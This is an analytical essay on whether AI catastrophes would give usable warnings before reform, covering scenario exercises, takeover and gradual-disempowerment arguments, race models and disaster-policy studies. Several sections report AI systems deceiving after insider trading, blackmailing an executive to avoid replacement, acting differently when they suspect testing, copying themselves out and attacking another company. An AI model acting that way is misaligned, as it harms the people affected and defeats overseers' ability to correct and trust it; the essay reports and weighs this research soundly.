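Researchers and officials now use the same methods for AI. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game developed by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and others, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. A 2024 paper by its organisers, based on 43 games, reports that players tended to race each other and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals. These results are some evidence of how people behave under the game's rules, but the rules were written by researchers who were already worried about a race. The game is more useful for giving officials first-hand experience of how hard it is to slow down when a competitor may not.

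AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story with two endings. In one, the leading companies keep racing and their AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the next month that he had read it. But when asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, he doubted it, because China might not pause too. He had read the scenario as a story about competition as much as one about safety. Its exact dates helped make it vivid but also made it easy to treat as a failed prediction if events ran late. Kokotajlo's own central estimate had already moved to 2028 by the time it came out.

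Government exercises have so far dealt mainly with familiar kinds of emergency. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises with AI companies in 2024 and used them as part of the basis for a guide, published in January 2025, to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. In Britain, a 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities and for the first time included an organised attempt to find faults in the assessment itself. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the British risk register treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks, not as a possible emergency of its own. The risk assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

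Some researchers think that AI scenarios go largely unused because nobody turns them into a list of things a government must be able to do. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Officials don't have to agree on how likely this is to ask who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power that agency would have to order a shutdown. The researchers propose choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible and checking each against a fixed list of government capabilities. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, they judged as many as 12 of the 13 indispensable, meaning that a gap in any one of those would defeat the response. Existing institutions seemed better able to deal with biological and cyber attacks.

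Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are only illustrative, since nobody rated a capability more than twice. The method addresses the weakness that Pam exposed, because it involves naming a capability such as "600 buses" rather than "transport problems", but it still doesn't fund anything. Barnett and Scher go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), proposing that governments build the legal and technical means to halt AI development before they have the political will to use them. In Kingdon's terms, that would put a solution in place before a window opens. An exercise used this way prepares for a real crisis rather than replacing it, so it helps only if the crisis leaves someone able to act.

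### Staged misbehaviour and the charge that it is contrived

Researchers can put an actual AI system into an invented situation and watch what it does, which they cannot do with a hurricane. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, the safety organisation Apollo Research showed a system based on GPT-4 making a simulated trade on an insider tip and then denying it. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a larger set of tests. A model managing a fictional company's e-mail received information that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in roughly 80% or more.

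Critics say such results are contrived. The experimenters had blocked the gentler options and placed the compromising e-mail where the model would find it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compare this research with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Others call the research self-serving. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would favour it.

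The researchers mainly reply that the tests are meant to show what a model can do, not how often it will do it. Car makers stage crash tests too, and people accept the results. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that current training rules out such behaviour, but it does not show that the behaviour is likely in ordinary use. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case outside the laboratory, but real incidents in 2026 have since provided evidence that was not staged.

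Critics also suggest that a model may be playing along with an obvious fiction. When Anthropic tested this, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated it was being tested. If those statements reflect how the model interpreted the scenario, an unconvincing test would make it look safer than it is. But a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

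As for self-interest, Anthropic's results reflected badly on its own product, and it published the code so that others could repeat the tests. This is stronger evidence against fraud than against cherry-picking. A company can gain from seeming both powerful and responsible, and safety organisations depend on donors who are already worried. Sceptics and researchers could resolve more of these doubts by agreeing before a test on which setup would be fair and what result would change their minds. Otherwise, each side is likely to see in a demonstration what it already believed, as happened with The Day After.

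## The case that some AI errors leave no chance to recover

Officials who ignored the lessons of Hurricane Pam could still learn them from Katrina, because the storm left the federal government, the state of Louisiana and most of the people of New Orleans able to act. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a bad enough error with AI would leave nobody able to act.

### Why trial and error can fail

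The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. He called a danger endurable if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple them for good. A conventional world war would be endurable for humanity, though terminal for many people. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole.

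People learned to live with cars, epidemics and chemical plants by having accidents and then changing what they did. Bostrom pointed out that this method requires survivors who can apply the lessons, so it cannot work for existential disasters. People have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before anything like it has happened. He expected this to be hard because people may not take a disaster seriously enough if nobody has ever seen one, and because every country benefits from prevention whoever pays, so each is tempted to let others pay. Toby Ord makes much the same argument in *The Precipice* (2020). The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), quotes Ord's view that such a catastrophe would be "the decisive moment of human history".

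This reasoning seems sound for the final error, but it doesn't rule out learning something beforehand. Bostrom himself noted that impacts by small asteroids help scientists estimate the odds of a large one. Theory can sometimes replace experience too. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations by others indicated that it would not. Nobody has a theory of AI good enough for a comparable calculation.

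### The chance of surviving until reform

Suppose each serious AI failure has a 10% chance of being unrecoverable, and governments reform only after the third. They reach reform only if all three failures are recoverable, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. In general, if each failure has a probability p of being unrecoverable and reform takes n failures, the chance of reaching reform is (1 − p)ⁿ.

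| Chance that each failure is unrecoverable | Reform after 1 failure | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

A government that reforms only after ten AI failures, each with a 1% chance of being unrecoverable, runs about the same risk as one that reforms after a single failure with a 10% chance. The chance of surviving every failure falls below 50% at the seventh failure if each carries a 10% risk, and at the sixty-ninth if each carries a 1% risk. Anyone content to let crises drive reform must therefore believe either that AI failures are very unlikely to be unrecoverable or that governments will learn quickly.

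The calculation assumes that each failure carries the same 10% risk of being unrecoverable, whatever happened before, and this may be wrong. The 10% may instead be the chance that all AI failures are unrecoverable, with a 90% chance that none is. In that case, the chance of surviving until reform is 90%, however many failures come first. People may also make partial repairs after each failure. If these halve the risk each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of surviving three failures rises to 83%.

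The risk may instead grow as AI becomes more capable. If it is 2% for the first failure, 8% for the second and 20% for the third, the chance of surviving all three is 72%, almost the same as before. But delay adds much more risk in this case, because a government that reformed after the first failure would face a risk of only 2%, compared with 28% for one that waited for the third.

### Losing the means of correction

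The size of a loss does not determine whether people can recover from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) illustrates this with Viking 1, a NASA lander that had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected something to go wrong, so they built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody could contact the lander again.

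The mistake was small, but it disabled the only channel through which engineers could have repaired it or any later mistake. An error that removes the people and institutions responsible for correction can be final even if it does little other damage. A large loss that spares them makes their work harder and more expensive. An AI system could gain lasting control over the companies, courts and armed forces able to shut it down without yet having killed anyone.

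Averages are a poor guide to errors of this kind. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 90% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of losing it. The average result after ten rounds is 357 times the original stake, but the gambler has a 65% chance of having nothing. Someone who stakes a small part of the money each time can recover from a loss and collect the average gain in the long run. Losing everything is called gambler's ruin, and Yudkowsky sees a similar danger in any project in which a bad enough failure rules out another attempt.

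Another of his examples is the fall of France in 1940, after Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where French defences were thin. France got another chance because other countries were still fighting Germany and eventually drove it out. NASA also later sent more spacecraft to Mars. In each case, someone outside the failure survived to put things right or do better next time. An AI failure confined to one company or country would leave outsiders too, but a worldwide one would not.

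### The fast route

Loss of control could come so quickly that nobody has time to respond. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term "first critical try" for the first use of an AI system able to kill everyone. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he contrasted this with ordinary science, where researchers can usually try again as often as they like. He argued that researchers were not on course to control a system that dangerous in time and at the first attempt, but he did not say that controlling it was impossible in principle.

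Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI. A passage from the book's online resources, quoted in a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides AI development into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. In the first period, researchers have to align the AI, meaning give it goals that are safe for people. Those goals have to stay safe in the second, under conditions that nobody could have tested without risking everyone's life. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, when a clever thief would repay the ten dollars.

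The argument has four premises: AI will at some point become able to defeat everyone who might stop it, it will try to do so, earlier tests will have failed to reveal or prevent this, and nobody will be able to undo the result.

Joe Carlsmith examines the first premise most closely in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He thinks people can and should try to prevent any single AI system from becoming powerful enough to take over, by keeping power widely distributed and continually improving defences. Preventing a group of AI systems from becoming able to take over together would be harder, because people will probably need some powerful systems to guard against others. He thinks some group is likely to gain this ability eventually if development continues unabated. So the premise looks plausible for AI systems collectively, though much less certain for any one of them.

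On the second premise, a choice can be irreversible without being dangerous. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water would get no second chance if it contained a deadly poison, but they needn't worry because poison is so unlikely. A first critical try is frightening only if AI has a substantial chance of having the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares give separate arguments that it does, and their conclusion depends on those arguments as much as on the lack of a second chance.

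The two sides disagree most about the third premise. Carlsmith notes that people landed on the Moon on the first attempt because they had practised under safer but sufficiently similar conditions. Yudkowsky answers with the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapour had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had relevant experience, ground tests and an excellent grasp of the physics, and researchers understand the inside of an AI system far less well. Yudkowsky does not deny that they can learn from weaker systems, but doubts they can learn enough. Two missions cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on how closely the last safe AI systems resemble the first dangerous ones.

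Clara Collier, who reviewed the book, argues in a passage quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that if AI progress is continuous, people will have "more than one shot at the goal". The main post in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it. Yudkowsky replies that the German invasion of France was continuous too, with battalions crossing the border one after another, yet France had no time to rebuild its defences. He is right that smooth progress can have a sudden result, just as a steadily growing army will at some point become strong enough to win. But the example does not show that AI will move as fast as the German army. If the dangerous period lasts years instead of weeks, people will have much more opportunity to learn from each system before they build the next.

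The fourth premise may be false for early systems. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards for catching and fixing a misaligned model, even after deployment. This could work while the model is too weak to resist being fixed. But Yudkowsky uses Viking 1 to argue that a repair channel can itself fail, so developers would still need to know when to stop relying on it.

### The slow route

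People could also lose control without any takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, people will lose much of the bargaining power that backs up their votes, even though they can still vote.

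This scenario can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Attempts to repair one part of society can weaken another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay an income to everyone they put out of work. Citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed revenue from them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with governments funded by oil, which have less reason to listen to the public.

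Gradual disempowerment meets almost none of the conditions in Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It is not sudden, it is part of daily life rather than rare, it affects everyone instead of one place or group, and the public and officials do not all learn of it at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single defining event.

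Slow-onset harm usually has to reach the agenda through statistics, as bird flu did. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which the economy grows, crime falls and public services become more efficient, while people have less and less say over any of it. Because the usual statistics would improve, this could be a crisis that never becomes visible. The researchers suggest new indicators, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These would help, but someone would still have to persuade officials that a rise in them was a bad sign.

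In the threshold model of policy change, the legislature stays just as able to act while pressure for reform builds. If unmet needs grow by $2 million a year and the legislature acts when they reach $10 million, reform comes after five years. If people steadily lose influence, so that the threshold rises by $1 million a year, reform takes ten years. If the threshold rises by $2 million a year, reform never comes.

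Visible crises might even speed up the process. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence that starts when institutions direct resources to whatever attracts the most attention. Human deliberation then seems slow and expensive, so institutions hand more decisions to AI, and people lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions. The early steps are plausible, since an emergency is a reason to prefer a faster decision-maker. The last step is less certain, because people can relearn a skill if they still have the authority to take the work back.

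Kasirzadeh's slow route ends in a visible disaster. In her account, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She imagines a world in 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and surveillance has stifled dissent. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, so regional conflicts grow into wars. The blackout would draw everyone's attention, but by then people would have lost much of their ability to respond.

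### Objections to the slow route

Petr Jedlička gives the most detailed critique in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He thinks these scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it, such as resistance from workers. When machines threatened their livelihoods, English textile workers smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects more resistance of this kind, because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

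If Jedlička is right, the slow route would become visible. Strikes, riots or an election fought over AI could supply the focusing event that the process lacks. He shows that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but not that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become less effective as AI improves surveillance and replaces human police and soldiers. A government facing unrest would also have a new reason to buy such systems.

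He also objects that the scenarios assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use AI. This matters because a country that had kept people in charge could help others recover, as France's allies helped France. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind economically and lose influence to the rest. That depends on how much growth it would have to give up, which nobody yet knows.

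More time should make the problem easier to correct. Carlsmith considers a case in which several AI systems each seize power without coordinating. If they act six months apart instead of a few days apart, people may be able to deal with the first before the second begins. That is a good reason to worry less about a slow series of recognisable attacks, but it is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, in which each step may be legal and popular and nobody knows there is anything to correct.

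Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her version of the argument. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. But governments stayed in place and economies were able to recover, so the pandemic is evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, not that the damage would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is reasonable, but she doesn't say what level of harm should count as a warning, and officials would need to know that before they could act on the results.

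The hardest claim to establish is that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet this standard, and neither does a temporary loss of control. Governments have often taken away people's rights and later restored them. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that past rulers were always limited by their need for people, and that AI could remove this limit for the first time.

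Some evidence suggests that influence can outlast economic usefulness. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but have a great deal of political power, and Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. Neither case is a full test, because pensioners live among workers and Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and army, but both suggest that strong institutions can survive the loss of some bargaining power. Partial reversal therefore seems likely as long as people still control something the system needs. For example, a country might put human judges back in its courts even if it could no longer run its electricity grid without AI.

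### How likely is a total loss of control?

Published estimates differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and then dies out at 50%, in addition to the risk from other causes. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 10%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 0.38%.

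These are personal judgements about an event with no precedent, and they measure somewhat different things. Extinction is a narrower outcome than permanent disempowerment, so the tournament figures probably understate the total risk as participants saw it. To calculate the odds of survival, we would need the chance that a single failure will be unrecoverable, which none of these estimates gives. If Ord's 10% were spread evenly over three failures, each would have about a 3.5% chance of being unrecoverable. A government that waited for the third failure would then run nearly three times the risk of one that reformed after the first.

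## The case that AI failures will give usable warnings

Waiting for a failure before acting is much less dangerous if the first failures are mild. People who expect this call such failures "warning shots", meaning real but limited AI failures that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act.

Early writing on AI risk often assumed that there would be no usable warnings. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay from early 2026, argues that this now looks less likely because developers keep changing their models, the models' abilities are uneven, and progress toward superhuman AI may be slow or stall. A model that is brilliant at programming but bad at judging people might try something ambitious and get caught. A model that expects its developers to retrain it soon might act despite poor odds because it may never get a better chance.

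### Why small failures might come first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will bring change gradually. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because organisations have to build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators before a new ability makes much difference.

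They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because a system has to prove itself in less critical work first. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order too literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with a factory.

Some real systems have failed in this way. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how far engineers could expand each trial. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which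 was notorious for lax safety, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes.

AI companies make a similar argument for releasing models in stages, which they call iterative deployment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often defended it as a way to acclimatise society. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, users and outside researchers can find faults the company missed, while those faults are still small.

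Both arguments concern systems that people have chosen to deploy, but failures can also happen before release. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal tests in the summer of 2026. Neither customers' caution nor a staged release can filter out such a failure. Slow adoption doesn't stop criminals from misusing AI either, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). For misuse, they rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want early-warning systems and better defences for hospitals and power grids, but call governments' efforts so far underwhelming.

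### What a usable warning requires

A failure gives a usable warning only if someone with the power to act sees it and people identify its cause correctly. The institutions that would respond must survive the failure and have enough time left to act. The failure must also resemble the larger danger closely enough that a remedy for one would help with the other.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours an immediate halt to frontier AI, adds to this list that the event should be sudden and surprising and should turn people against AI development. But it requires only that people blame AI, whether or not AI was responsible. That might be enough for a campaign to stop AI altogether, but a narrower reform depends on correctly identifying what went wrong.

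The table applies some of these conditions to four possible warnings. The first three come from the essay's main cases, and the essay lists the fourth without assessing it.

| Possible warning | Would people notice? | Could they trace it to AI? | Does it resemble loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic started with AI's help | Yes | Perhaps never | Very little |
| A cyberattack on a pipeline or power grid | If it disrupts daily life | Often | Partly, if AI agents acted on their own |
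| Armed robots in war and policing | Only gradually | Yes, but they may blame the manufacturer or the police | Very little |
| An AI system caught copying itself out of a company | Only if the company discloses it | Yes | Closely |

The failures people are most likely to notice may therefore be the least informative about loss of control. A pandemic would be impossible to miss, but scientists still disagree about where the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 came from, and a virus might carry no sign that AI had helped design it. A pandemic could also keep governments too busy to deal with AI in time.

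The attention a failure gets also depends on more than its technical severity. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransom attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

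### How people could waste a warning

The writer Gwern objects that people have to infer that an event is a warning shot, because nothing terrible has happened yet and others may see only a minor bug. Weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the attack, some observers suspected that the company had staged it to show off its models, though Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative* (2026) found no evidence of this.

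Independent investigation can settle some of these doubts. OpenAI let outside researchers study the attack, but Platformer points out that no law required it to disclose so much. Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which would make warnings depend less on a company's goodwill.

A company may also accept that something went wrong but fix only the symptom. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online resources for their book. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable fault in wiring near a leaking coolant line. They also found that pure oxygen and flammable materials had made the fire worse. They could do this because they understood every component. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour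 becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it.

Some safeguards work even when nobody fully understands the failure. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too sharply, whatever the reason. A similar limit on an AI system could prevent harm from a fault that nobody understands, as long as the system can't get around the limit.

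Repeated warnings may lose their effect. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI system lied to its makers or tried to escape, yet when models did so in laboratory tests, the response was mostly indifference. A slightly more competent attempt will seem familiar. Officials did act on a gradual trend in bird flu, but a trend in AI failures will be visible only if somebody keeps comparable records.

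Even a shocking event may lead to the wrong remedy. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself, and rush ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that response a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably see some merit in it, since they think AI often helps defenders more than attackers. So both sides could agree that a warning had occurred and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

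The most serious objection is that more capable systems may fail less visibly. An AI system strong enough to defeat everyone would have no reason to reveal itself early, so any warning has to come from a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. Leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, according to an account of the International AI Safety Report 2026 in the newsletter Awesome Agents. A fall in detected failures could mean either that models are safer or that they hide their failures better, just as the Board of Trade could not tell from a clean casualty record whether its lifeboat rules were adequate. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

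Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect the inside of a model, whereas a deceived person can't look inside a liar's mind, and they can use other AI systems to detect deception. Many companies also run many models, so one model that fails to hide a fault might expose the same fault in others. These are good reasons to expect some warnings from today's systems, but weaker reasons to expect one from the last system that people can still control.

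### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

Even if everyone understands a warning, competitors may keep racing. Tan's model, which first appeared in December 2025, has two players, such as the United States and China. The first to deploy advanced AI is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it, and π is the probability that the AI is safe. D is the cost of a disaster to each player, and I is the leader's cost of deployment. The expected payoffs are:

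Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives (1 − 2S)πV − I. The loss from disaster cancels out because a global disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so holding back offers no protection from it.

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize of 100, deployment costs 8, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe.

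| Cost of disaster to each player | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | −20 | 72 |
| 500 | −28 | −100 | 72 |
| 1,000 | −128 | −200 | 72 |

If a warning raised the expected cost from 100 to 500, players would expect to lose by deploying, but each would still rather lead than follow. Tan calls this situation the suicide region. At a cost of 500, it covers every prize worth between 10 and 135. At a cost of 1,000, it extends to 260, because more deployments carry an expected loss and the race prevents none of them.

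A warning could even make a company more eager to lead. If it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60% chance, it has an extra reason to get there first. With a loss from disaster of 500, its advantage from leading rises from 72 to 172, and with a loss of 1,000 it rises to 272.

Tan concludes that a warning will slow the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could impose a penalty for failure on the leader alone. In the example, the penalty would have to reach 360, because the leader expects to pay it only one time in five. Tan also proposes that the leader forfeit a deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that loss would be certain, 72 would be enough. Alternatively, the players could agree to share the prize, and if the follower received 45% of it, neither would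 gain by going first.

### Does the cancellation survive its assumptions?

The loss from disaster cancels only because the model leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each player, and that a player who holds back thinks there is some chance that the rival will too. If the loss from disaster is 500, holding back is better when that chance is above 72%. If the loss is 1,000, the chance only has to be above 36%. A warning that doubles the expected loss therefore halves the chance needed to justify holding back. If the loss is only 100, deploying is better even when the rival is certain to hold back, because it is still worth 52 rather than 0.

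Tan discusses a RAND study by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, which similarly found that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players deciding whether to race, whereas in a race already under way each player assumes the other will continue. That may describe the present well, but it is an assumption about what rivals believe, and a warning or a treaty with inspections could change those beliefs.

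A warning can also lower the estimated probability that the AI is safe. If the estimate falls from 80% to 40%, the advantage of leading falls from 72 to 32. The advantage doesn't disappear until the estimate drops below 8%, so doubt alone would have to be extreme to stop the race.

The result also depends on the winner taking everything, which may not happen because rivals can often copy a new AI model within months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. If the follower gets 30% of the prize, the advantage of leading is only 24. The costs of a disaster also cancel out only if it hurts both players equally. Most accidents hurt the company or country responsible more than its rivals, as happened with Cruise, so the model fits a global catastrophe better than the limited failures that might serve as warnings.

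AI companies' actions since then are mixed evidence. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have an option to slow or pause frontier AI. About 1,300 people later signed a statement by AI company employees asking the US government to help pace progress, according to Clark. But when OpenAI rated its Astra model a critical cybersecurity risk that August, it kept to its plan for a wide release, according to Zvi's *AI #181*. This looks more like companies wanting to stop together than companies not caring about the risk, but none has yet stopped alone.

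### Observations that could separate the two views

The dispute is partly about speed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, according to *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor call the rate of adoption in consequential work a key measure to track. If hospitals, banks and power companies still take years to trust a new system with important decisions, there will be more chances to catch its faults. Giving new models that authority within weeks would remove the safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

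It would also help to record how capable each failing system was and how much authority it had. If AI failures give usable warnings, serious failures should mostly appear first in weaker systems with limited permissions. A series of serious failures in the most capable unreleased models would count against this view.

Investigators could search old records with newer tools to find out what share of failures everyone missed at the time. If that share falls as models improve, detection is keeping up, but if it rises, the recent lack of noticed failures is less reassuring. Before each new model, researchers could also use experience with the last one to record which failures they expect, and test whether earlier repairs still work in unfamiliar situations. Frequent surprises would suggest that small failures teach people little about larger ones.

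Tan's model predicts that companies will keep going after a clear warning unless their rivals stop too or a government changes what they stand to gain. If a leading company paused for months on its own while its rivals carried on, that would be good evidence against the model.

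## Whether disasters in fact lead to reform

A warning about AI will help only if governments act on it. There have been too few serious AI failures to show how often governments would, but floods, storms and earthquakes are common enough for researchers to compare the responses of many governments. Two studies from Uppsala University in Sweden did this with much the same data and came to different conclusions.

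### Disasters and policy in 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, used reports from a United Nations programme, the Hyogo Framework for Action. Governments reported up to four times between 2007 and 2015, each time scoring themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks, such as early warning, for reducing the harm from disasters. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy change as the difference between a country's average score for 2007–2011 and its average for 2011–2015.

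They compared this change with the number of natural disasters each country had between 2007 and 2011, and with the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses. A severe year in one country may be ordinary in another, so they divided each figure by the country's long-term average, using a database of 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011. If disasters lead to reform, the countries that were hit harder than usual should have improved their scores more.

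About three-quarters of the 85 countries reported some improvement, but it had no general relationship with the number or severity of the disasters they had suffered. Any relationship tended to be slightly negative. The result held for averages going back 10, 20, 30 or 40 years, and neither national income nor a country's starting score explained it. The one partial exception was that countries reported somewhat more progress on preparedness and on making disaster risk a national priority after unusually large economic losses, though this depended on the choice of baseline.

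Countries with similar disasters could respond very differently. Japan, which had the earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, had economic losses 3.4 times the long-term average, but its score did not change. Chile's losses were almost 5.5 times the average, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase. The largest increase, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

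Japan's result also suggests that these scores can miss substantial reforms. In 2012 the country replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one, but its scores, which cover disaster policy in general, did not change.

Officials who grade their own work may exaggerate, but they may also become harsher critics after a disaster. Someone who gave a country's flood defences a 4 before a flood might give better defences a 3 afterwards, having seen the old ones fail, which would hide real reform. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little reason to distort the reports, because they were voluntary and no money depended on them. They also compared the reports from Swaziland and Chile with published research. But they chose those two countries because their scores had risen most, so this check could not reveal countries that reformed without reporting it.

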